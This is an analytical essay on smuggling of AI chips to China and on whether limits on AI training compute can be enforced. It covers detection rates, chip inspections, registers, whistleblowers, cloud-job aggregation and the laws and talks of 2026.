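The smuggled share of the world's computing power may still shrink. If the world starts with 20 million H100-equivalents and doubles its total every year, it has 640 million after five years, and a smuggled stock of one million is less than 0.2 percent of that. The smaller share is reassuring only if the controls are meant to preserve an American lead rather than to prevent a particular dangerous use.

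Better enforcement also takes longer to help when smuggled chips accumulate. If the authorities stopped all smuggling once the stock had reached a million chips, buyers would still have 600,000 of them two years later.

### Enough chips in one place

Chips that train a model together exchange results continually, so developers normally put them in one building, or in a few buildings connected by very fast links. A thousand owners with a few smuggled chips each can run finished models or train modest ones, but they cannot easily combine their chips for a run that needs 29,000 H100s for a hundred days.

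In July 2024, Semafor reported that the quantities of chips on sale were too small for a technology giant but could supply research institutions or start-ups. A year later, according to Quartz, Chinese firms were planning to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China. If the firms spread the chips evenly, each site would have about 3,200 and would need about two and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Half of the chips in one place could complete the same run in about 50 days.

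These were only plans, and the firms may not have obtained the chips. But few companies would plan data centres on this scale unless they expected a regular supply.

Some evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers have trained models on smuggled chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

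Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims to have found stronger evidence inside the models. Training starts from random values, and he believes their pattern depends on the type of chip used. According to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), he says traces of this pattern show that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their newest models on Blackwell chips. Even if his method is sound, it can identify only the type of chip, not the country it was in. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Chips rented abroad could therefore explain at least some of what DePue found.

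### Success attracts imitators

A trader who watches a competitor sell banned servers for a year without trouble will probably conclude that the risk is low, whatever BIS says. The competitor's customers are also easy to find. From May 2025, vendors in China openly promoted Nvidia's B200 chips on TikTok and the social network RedNote, and offered testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

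CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two may advertise the same server.

The open sale of restricted chips in China is weak evidence that smugglers elsewhere feel safe, because the sellers are not breaking Chinese law. But it does make it easier to start smuggling. A distributor in Malaysia who is tempted to divert a few servers does not have to search for a buyer and can look up the price.

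In 2023, CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs did more of the smuggling than sophisticated, state-backed networks. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* now describes a well-organised ecosystem that adapts as the controls tighten. Some of the change may only reflect better reporting, since investigators had hardly looked at the trade in 2023.

Three things limit growth in the number of smugglers. Newcomers compete for customers, which should lower the markup. The inexperienced ones make mistakes that can expose their partners, and all of them depend on the same legal trade for their chips. But resellers' prices rose more than fivefold in the year to December 2026, so competition has not yet made smuggling unattractive.

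### Too many schemes to pursue

Each new smuggler can also make the others safer by leaving enforcers less attention for each one. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of drug policy, illustrated this effect with a classroom in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). A teacher can give her full attention to a child who throws a spitball if the rest of the class is quiet, but in an unruly class she is too busy breaking up a fight to notice. The same teacher and children may end up with a quiet class or an unruly one because of accidents at the start.

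Suppose investigators can pursue 50 smuggling schemes a year and always punish the people they pursue. If there are 100 schemes, each smuggler faces a 50 percent risk. If there are 500, the risk is 10 percent. When smuggling breaks even at a risk of 25 percent, as in the earlier example of servers that resell for 1.5 times their cost, the tipping point is

50 ÷ 0.25 = 200 schemes.

With fewer than 200 schemes, smuggling loses money on average, so some smugglers give up, which increases the risk for the rest. With more than 200, smuggling is profitable, and newcomers reduce the risk for everyone. Either a low or a high level of smuggling can therefore persist under the same laws and with the same number of investigators.

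A larger enforcement budget may achieve little unless it moves the trade past the tipping point. With 500 schemes, doubling capacity to 100 raises the risk to only 20 percent, so smuggling is still profitable. Increasing capacity to 130 raises the risk to 26 percent, and smugglers start to leave. Once fewer than 200 schemes remain, the original capacity of 50 is enough to keep the number down. This is why Kleiman argued that even a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect.

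Higher prices lower the tipping point. If servers resell for twice their cost, smuggling breaks even at a 50 percent risk, and the tipping point falls to 100 schemes. A trade of 150 schemes that had been shrinking would then begin to grow, even if investigators worked as hard as before.

Kleiman also showed how the authorities might succeed without extra capacity. In his example, Al and Bob would each have to pay $10 to obey a rule, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person. If both break the rule, each has a 50 percent chance of punishment and an expected loss of $7.50, so breaking it is cheaper than obeying. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he obeys because he is sure to be punished otherwise. Bob is then the only possible offender, so he obeys too, and the authorities do not have to punish anyone.

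BIS could use this method by announcing which cases it will pursue first, such as very large server orders. It should work best on companies that BIS can name and watch, including server builders, distributors and cloud companies. Brokers would escape a priority list more easily because they can split orders and switch companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, makes a similar point about the November 2026 rule in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. He welcomes the new licence requirements for five countries, but warns that closing some loopholes makes others more important.

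The ChinaTalk discussion also suggests that export controls need their "BNP Paribas moment". The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions. A single case that ended in a penalty of that size against a large company would show its competitors that they might be next.

Nobody knows which side of the tipping point the chip trade is on. The Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. So few cases might mean that investigators face hundreds of schemes, more than they can handle, or that prosecutors have concentrated on a few large ones. Schemes also differ much more in size than Kleiman's model allows. An agency that could pursue only the two biggest schemes would leave nearly all smugglers alone but might still stop much of the smuggling.

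### The H20 ban of 2025

In April 2025, the United States stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20. Several Chinese distributors responded by starting to sell B200s in May to companies that supply data centres. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, the Financial Times's Wu and Olcott (2025) examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people who knew the deals, and found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had been sold in China in about three months.

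If an eight-chip server cost $500,000, the buyers got about 2,000 servers, equivalent to 40,000 H100s. A single buyer with all of them could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. The sales would also be a third of the average quarterly total implied by Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, so the Financial Times may have seen a substantial part of the trade.

Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). This is probably true, but the buyers evidently still thought the chips were worth having.

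Chinese developers would have wanted B200s even if they could still have bought H20s lawfully, because a B200 has about 17 times the arithmetic power of an H20. The ban on H20s may still have led some companies to turn to smugglers. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) puts the start of the sales about a month after the ban. But the B200 had only recently become available in large numbers, which could also explain the timing.

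Sales data from before April and after July would help separate the two explanations. In mid-July, the administration announced that it would allow H20 sales again (Fortune, 2025). If the ban had caused most of the smuggling, smuggling should have fallen once Chinese companies could buy H20s again. The published estimates cover whole years, so they cannot show whether it did.

The episode is better evidence about deterrence. Whatever caused the new demand, smugglers met it within weeks. If fear of punishment had been holding them back, they would probably have demanded much higher prices before taking on more work. But B200s became widely available, and late in 2025 the reported markup on the newer B300 servers was still as low as 18 percent. When smugglers respond to rising demand mainly by delivering more rather than charging more, they are probably not much afraid of being caught.

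By late 2026, with prices several times higher and servers scarce, smugglers no longer seemed able to meet demand at will.

### How many smuggled chips are too many

Before most of this smuggling took place, a 2023 CNAS paper said that the number of smuggled chips should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds a year, well below the thousands or even tens of thousands that one frontier AI laboratory then needed. CNAS thought China would have to supply several such laboratories to keep pace with the United States. The target holds up reasonably well even when smuggled chips accumulate. At 900 chips a year, the stock would level off at 4,500, near the bottom of the range that one laboratory needed.

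Grunewald and Aird (2023) set a much higher figure in *AI chip smuggling into China*, the longer report behind the CNAS paper. They judged that smuggling would partly void the restrictions if it brought in more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, enough to sustain at least one Chinese laboratory. They admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. It marks the point at which the controls begin to fail, whereas CNAS's few hundred chips were a goal for enforcement.

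CNAS did not expect smuggling to stay within its goal. It guessed that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and that a determined effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year. Its simulation results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The random inspections that CNAS proposed could not have shown whether smuggling stayed within CNAS's goal. CNAS calculated that 229 checks among one million exported chips would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 chips, but they would have only a 19 percent chance of detecting a loss of 900. CNAS estimated that a programme able to check 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, which BIS could have afforded, but BIS did not create one.

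CNAS's later estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 is well over a hundred times the 2023 goal and more than five times the 25,000 chips at which Grunewald and Aird expected partial failure. Only the low end of CNAS's range, about 10,000 chips, is below that level. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI.

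The old figures may be too strict for 2026 if the aim is to stop Chinese laboratories from keeping up, because leading developers now use far more chips. The campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will have the computing power of more than 300,000 B300s, according to Grunewald. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, that is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's estimate, all the chips that smugglers delivered in 2025 would have only about two-thirds as much computing power.

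CNAS also worried about models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for these abilities, so the 2023 figures may now be too high.

### Licensed chips, Huawei chips and smuggled chips

Smuggling looks less important when compared with licensed sales. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for sale between December 2025 and May 2026. If each chip counts as about one H100, that is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

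Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) forecast in *The Substrate*, the newsletter of its compute policy team, that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent of this supply would be licensed H200s and 25 percent Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that companies abroad had made illegally for Huawei. The table converts his shares at 2.5 H100s to a B300.

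| Supply in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed American chips, approved | about 900,000 | Reuters |
| Licensed H200s, expected deliveries | 480,000 | Grunewald |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | Grunewald |
| Smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends | 120,000 | Grunewald |
| Smuggled chips, if the pace of 2025 continued | 480,000 | Epoch AI |

The forecast of licensed deliveries now looks too high. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China (Jordamøn, 2026, *Two Can Play at That Game*), and about 600,000 of the licensed chips were still waiting in Hong Kong in November. If none of the expected H200s reached their buyers and the rest of the forecast was right, the illegal share would rise from 15 to about 38 percent even with no increase in smuggling. If smuggling also continued at its 2025 pace,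 smuggled chips would make up about 70 percent of the new supply.

The smuggled share is a poor measure of enforcement because the United States could reduce it by licensing more chips, and Beijing can increase it by keeping licensed chips out. The number of smuggled chips is a better measure, although licensing affects that too. A company that can lawfully buy H200s has less reason to pay a smuggler for them, but may still want a smuggled B300.

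Domestic production is also uncertain. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Jordamøn. If each had half the computing power of an H100, meeting the target would add 375,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Grunewald expected from all Ascends made in China. He thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production until 2027, so Huawei may well have missed its target.

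Renting may matter more than any of these sources. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI computing power from chips they rent abroad. Grunewald cites an estimate that ByteDance's largest joint cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026. That would be about as much computing power as Epoch AI believes smugglers delivered in 2024 and 2025 combined.

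### Are the controls failing?

Grunewald, who wrote *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, told The Economist for *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* that smuggled chips had made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity in 2024. He still wants the United States to strengthen the controls. His forecast put China's total chip supply for 2026, including licensed chips, at about what the Abilene campus alone will hold, which is a reason to think the controls still work.

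Others think the controls are failing. Quartz wrote in 2025 that the black market had made the debate about easing them "largely academic". Jordamøn argues that the smuggling prosecutions revealed leaks "at every seam", and that China learned from repeated American reversals not to depend on American chips. Shanghai and other cities, for example, now require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The argument about reversals concerns the purpose of the controls, and it would apply even if nobody smuggled chips.

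The two sides disagree less about the facts than they used to. Nvidia had long said it saw no evidence that computers with its chips were being smuggled. In December 2026, according to The Standard, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed they were. The size of the trade and the number of chips China would have without the controls remain uncertain.

By a rough calculation, smuggling may have replaced less than a fifth of the chips China lost to the controls. China provided about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to The Economist, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China had kept a 22 percent share, it would have had about 4.8 million. It obtained about 1.2 million lawfully, so the controls may have reduced its supply by 3.6 million, and smuggling replaced 660,000 of those.

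The result changes if China would have had a smaller share anyway, for instance because American companies were spending much more on data centres. With a share of 11 percent, China would have had 2.4 million, and smuggling would have made up for more than half of the loss. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing power, and the calculation leaves out rented chips, which reduce the loss further.

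On either assumption, Chinese companies would have had more chips without the controls, so it is reasonable to call the controls effective at holding China back. Whether they are effectively enforced depends on how much evasion the rule can tolerate, and the researchers who named a figure in advance chose at most 25,000 chips a year. Smugglers almost certainly exceeded that in 2025 and probably did in 2024, and the events of 2025 suggest that they had little fear of punishment. By that standard, the United States did not effectively enforce its chip controls in those two years.

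Grunewald's position is consistent with this, because a badly enforced rule can still make chips scarce. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the standard, and a better count of smuggled chips would settle only part of it. The count would matter more for 2026. Grunewald expected smugglers to deliver at most 120,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. Even if that was right, the total could still be several times too high.

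## Whether limits on training compute can be enforced

Chip controls can serve their purpose even if smugglers get hundreds of thousands of chips through, because the buyers may still have far fewer than they want. A limit on training compute may fail with far less evasion. If its purpose is to keep anyone from creating a model above a certain size, one undetected training run is enough to defeat it.

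### The one-run problem

A detection rate that is high enough to enforce a restriction on chips can be too low to enforce a limit on training compute. Suppose the authorities have a 90 percent chance of stopping each evader. If ten smugglers each try to deliver 1,000 chips, an average of 1,000 of the 10,000 chips will get through. If ten developers each attempt a forbidden training run, the chance that the authorities stop all ten is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), so at least one developer will probably end up with a forbidden model.

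If a developer trains a model that exceeds the limit, the violation is hard to reverse because the model can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. At two bytes per number, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that people could copy an illegal model's weights without anyone noticing and run the model on consumer graphics chips. Prosecutors could still punish the developer, but they could not be sure of finding every copy.

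The argument is weaker if the limit is meant to slow the whole field, for example to give safety researchers more time. If nine developers obey and one cheats, most of the field has still slowed down. The cheater also has trouble profiting openly, because selling access to a model that is suspiciously better than everyone else's is likely to prompt an investigation, and serving millions of customers takes a lot of chips. But a company or an army could use the model in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use.

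Shavit thinks that failing to detect a training run may have limited consequences if the run uses less than twice the permitted compute, because extra compute improves a model only slowly. A government that wants to prevent a particular capability could therefore set the limit at half the amount it considers dangerous. That margin would protect against small violations but not against a developer who ignores the limit altogether.

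### Chips and days

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40 percent of its peak rate. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 100,000 H100s the run takes about 29 days, and with 10,000 it takes about 290 days. A thousand would need almost eight years.

A developer can train a model on fewer chips by taking longer, but cannot wait indefinitely. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, which would take at least 5,300 H100s. They count a rule as "effectively safe" if it forces a violator to take three years or more. They argue that by then other models will be better and the authorities will have had time to react. To cause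 that delay, the rule would have to limit a violator to at most about 2,600 H100s.

Their argument works if the rest of the field keeps moving. Under a cap, law-abiding developers stop at the limit, so a forbidden model that arrives three years late might still be the most powerful in the world. A cap can even make slow cheating more attractive. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

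longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending),

where each term is a continuously compounded yearly rate. When all three grow quickly, a developer who starts later with better equipment and more money overtakes one who started early. At present rates the formula gives about four and a half months. If a strict treaty slowed all three, Rahman estimates, the limit would rise to about two years.

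A developer needs about 21,000 H100s to finish 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months, but fewer than 4,000 if the training run lasts two years. If a treaty slowed AI progress, longer runs would become more worthwhile, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

### Shavit's inspections

In 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to find large training runs without watching every chip. Software built into each chip would save a copy of the weights held in its memory at random moments and compute a short fingerprint from them. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would keep a register of who owned each chip.

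Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, confirm each one's serial number, check for tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for each fingerprint and showed how much computation had gone into the model. Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit looked for tests that needed less computation but would still expose a fake. As in nuclear safeguards, refusing an inspection would count against the owner.

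Suppose a run uses 10,000 registered chips and inspectors check 3 in every 10,000 chips on the register each month. The chance that they miss every chip in the run is

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they have about a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one. The chance depends on the size of the cluster:

| H100s in the run | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Chance of sampling at least one in a month |
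|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 95% |
| 3,000 | 2.6 years | 59% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 26% |

A smaller cluster is more likely to escape inspection in any one month, but it takes many more months to finish training. Over a whole run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would make about 28 checks on its chips on average, for every cluster size in the table.

These figures assume that every chip is registered, that inspectors choose chips at random, that the owner cannot swap in another chip, and that each sampled chip holds a truthful record of its work. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of chips would have none after 30 days. That would lower the 95 percent figure only to 94 percent. If half of the chips held false records that inspectors believed, it would fall to 78 percent.

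Sampling a chip also cannot prove a violation until the run exceeds the limit. With 10,000 chips, the developer breaks a cap of 10²⁶ operations only after 290 days, when the run may be almost finished. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. He suggests that inspectors who want to intervene sooner could look for runs that have used a fraction of the forbidden amount.

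If developers had to declare any run above 10²⁵ operations, a secret run on 10,000 chips would become illegal after 29 days. Inspectors would then have about 260 days to find and stop it before it reached the cap. That would bring enforcement much closer to passing Nitze's test, which requires detecting a violation in time to deny the violator the benefit.

The number of inspectors needed would be manageable. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. He calculated that about 232 inspectors could look for training runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. They would have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Checking 3 in every 10,000 chips each month on a register of 22 million would take about 80 inspectors.

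A lower limit would be much harder to enforce. Rahman describes a 2025 treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 29,000 chip-days. The same monthly sampling would have only a 25 percent chance of ever sampling such a run, and inspectors would need about ten times as many checks to raise that to 95 percent.

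Shavit's proposal has another gap, because chips that train models can also simulate the climate, and he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish the two uses. He would therefore exempt some chips from keeping records until someone found a way. The guarantee would cover only the chips that owners allowed inspectors to monitor, and governments would have to press owners to include more.

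### Chips outside the register

Random checks cannot find a training run on unregistered chips. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate them. He concluded that, because of these chips, the scheme could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

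Smuggled chips raise that minimum. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If 1.5 percent of them were in one place, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, and inspectors working from the register could not sample any of them. Nobody knows whether one organisation has gathered that many smuggled chips, but one that bought them for ordinary commercial reasons could later use them to break a cap.

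A training limit would therefore require much stricter chip controls than the United States has now. Even if smugglers delivered only 900 chips a year, within CNAS's 2023 goal, a single buyer could eventually accumulate 4,500 working chips and use them to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 21 months, within Rahman's two years. Smuggling on this scale would hardly affect competition between American and Chinese companies, but it could be enough to defeat a training limit.

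If an evader mixes registered and unregistered chips, and half of the 10,000 chips in a run are registered, the chance of sampling at least one registered chip is still 78 percent a month. The evader's safest choice is to use only unregistered chips, so the scheme depends heavily on how hard those are to collect.

Registering existing chips would also be difficult. Owners of smuggled chips in China have reason to hide them, because declaring the serial numbers could help American prosecutors trace the suppliers. Governments that wanted a complete register might have to offer an amnesty, which would reward some of the people the chip controls were meant to deter.

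### More than one way to get caught

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. An evader will usually choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating on declared chips but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a sensible evader would build a hidden data centre, and the system's real detection rate would be close to 20 percent.

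The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle address all four problems:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip's record of its work | Owners or suppliers might tamper with it |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | A small run can hide in the margin of error |
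| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from employees | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Shavit relied mainly on records that the chips themselves produce. Baker and colleagues worry that a government may not trust chips made by its rival, and that owners cannot add the necessary features to many older chips. Their proposal therefore includes taps and sensors that both sides could examine and attach to existing equipment. It covers the large-scale use of models as well as training.

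Several imperfect layers of enforcement can catch many more violations than one. If three layers each catch half of all violations and their failures are unrelated, an evader gets past all three only one time in eight. But the failures may be related, since a government that controls the building, the staff and the inspectors' access could weaken several layers at once.

Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion about meters that would count operations inside chips. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter the results. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another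 four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, governments could not rely on it until between 2032 and 2034.

A fixed cap on training compute would not last even if compute could be measured perfectly. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Baker and colleagues think governments probably cannot prevent runs of a given size indefinitely. Verification could instead help governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, a cap that holds for five years may have succeeded if someone uses that time to prepare.

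### Whistleblowers

Reports from employees need no new technology, so governments could start with them. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between inspectors and staff. The meetings would make it harder for an employer to silence a potential informant. Employees would also need to see some of what their company had told the inspectors so that they could recognise a false declaration.

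Large training projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, according to the paper. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for a team of 20.

The calculation is too optimistic about a government that breaks its own promise. Such a government could choose loyal people, watch them closely, threaten their families and tell only a few of them what the project was for. AI systems that write code and run experiments may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken this layer further. A company in a country with independent courts is much easier to expose than such a government.

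According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of the chip export rules and let them report anonymously. The scheme would resemble the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Rahman proposes a similar programme for forbidden training runs. The chip programme could also help to enforce a training limit, because a report of smuggled servers might lead inspectors to a hidden cluster.

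### Runs split between cloud accounts

A developer that rents chips could try to hide a large training run by dividing it between accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist compare this to breaking up a bank deposit into payments too small for the bank to report. They believe providers could detect a divided run, mostly with information they already collect for billing and maintenance.

In one proposed method, the compute provider first flags any job whose total operations, speed or amount of data exchanged between chips suggests it might be training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested level for flagging is 10²⁴. A program then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run at the same time and exchange data. If the combined operations or speed is too high, a regulator investigates.

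The limit on computing speed makes it hard to evade the cap by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a period of three years, regulators would have to investigate anyone who steadily uses more than about 2,600 H100s. Many honest customers would exceed that level, so regulators would have to clear them quickly. Disguising the work would not help an evader much, because fake activity can add to the recorded operations without reducing the number that training requires.

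The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Cloud providers only partly share such information today, and sharing it across borders would require governments to agree. Adding up a customer's jobs also fails if the customer uses front companies that the providers do not recognise, and the chip trade gives little reason to think that providers would always recognise them. Cloud records also cannot reveal a training run on chips that the developer owns.

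Seferis and Fist defend the method by reasoning through possible attacks, but they do not test it on real frontier workloads. Rahman adds that a developer might spread a large run over many small sites at greater cost, but thinks a chip registry, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such runs detectable.

### What existing laws allow

Authorities can act against a developer who ignores the duties that come with a compute threshold. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

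The American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a company that has bought 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, a $1 million fine is 0.4 percent of what it paid for the chips. Even the certainty of paying that fine would hardly deter it from a profitable training run. The European fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which is enough to affect its decisions. A developer with little revenue and no European customers has much less to fear from the European fine.

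These authorities would first have to learn about the run. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold and a former US federal reporting rule both relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. President Biden issued the federal rule in 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the rule proved that such reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody learned how accurate the reports would be if companies had a strong reason to lie. A cap would give them such a reason, so good compliance with the threshold laws would be weak evidence that developers would obey a cap.

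### Pacing proposals and talks in 2026

By early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted a binding cap on training compute, and no governments had announced an agreed way to verify one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" that would combine a chip registry, production limits and chips that stop working after a set number of operations. It does not assume that the political will or the technology exists yet. In late November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and said it could not wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

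The Trump administration has chosen self-regulation. Six companies signed a White House accord in September centred on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of the announced milestones limits how much compute a company may use. The auditors could eventually examine compute records, but their announced task so far is to monitor model safety.

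The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

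Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would cover how militaries use AI, not the amount of compute used to train it.

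Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position. If the two countries agreed on a cap and one broke it, the other could respond with sanctions, export controls or its own larger training runs. Baker and colleagues also list cyberattacks and military strikes. All of these would hurt both sides, so a government might hesitate to use them if the evidence were ambiguous. The paper suggests starting with requests for clarification and closer inspections, then temporary pauses at the suspected data centres.

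A more modest proposal would limit how companies divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company logs all its chip-hours by purpose and publishes the totals. In the paper's example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66 percent of its computing power on research to make models more capable. With pacing, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

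Dean and Larsen think basic logging is too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to mislabel their work. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that meant a company could hide 6 percent of its computing power, it could use at most 26 percent of that power for research instead of 20, still far below 66. But a company with a million H100s could use the hidden 60,000 to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days, so an audit accurate enough to slow the field could still miss such a run.
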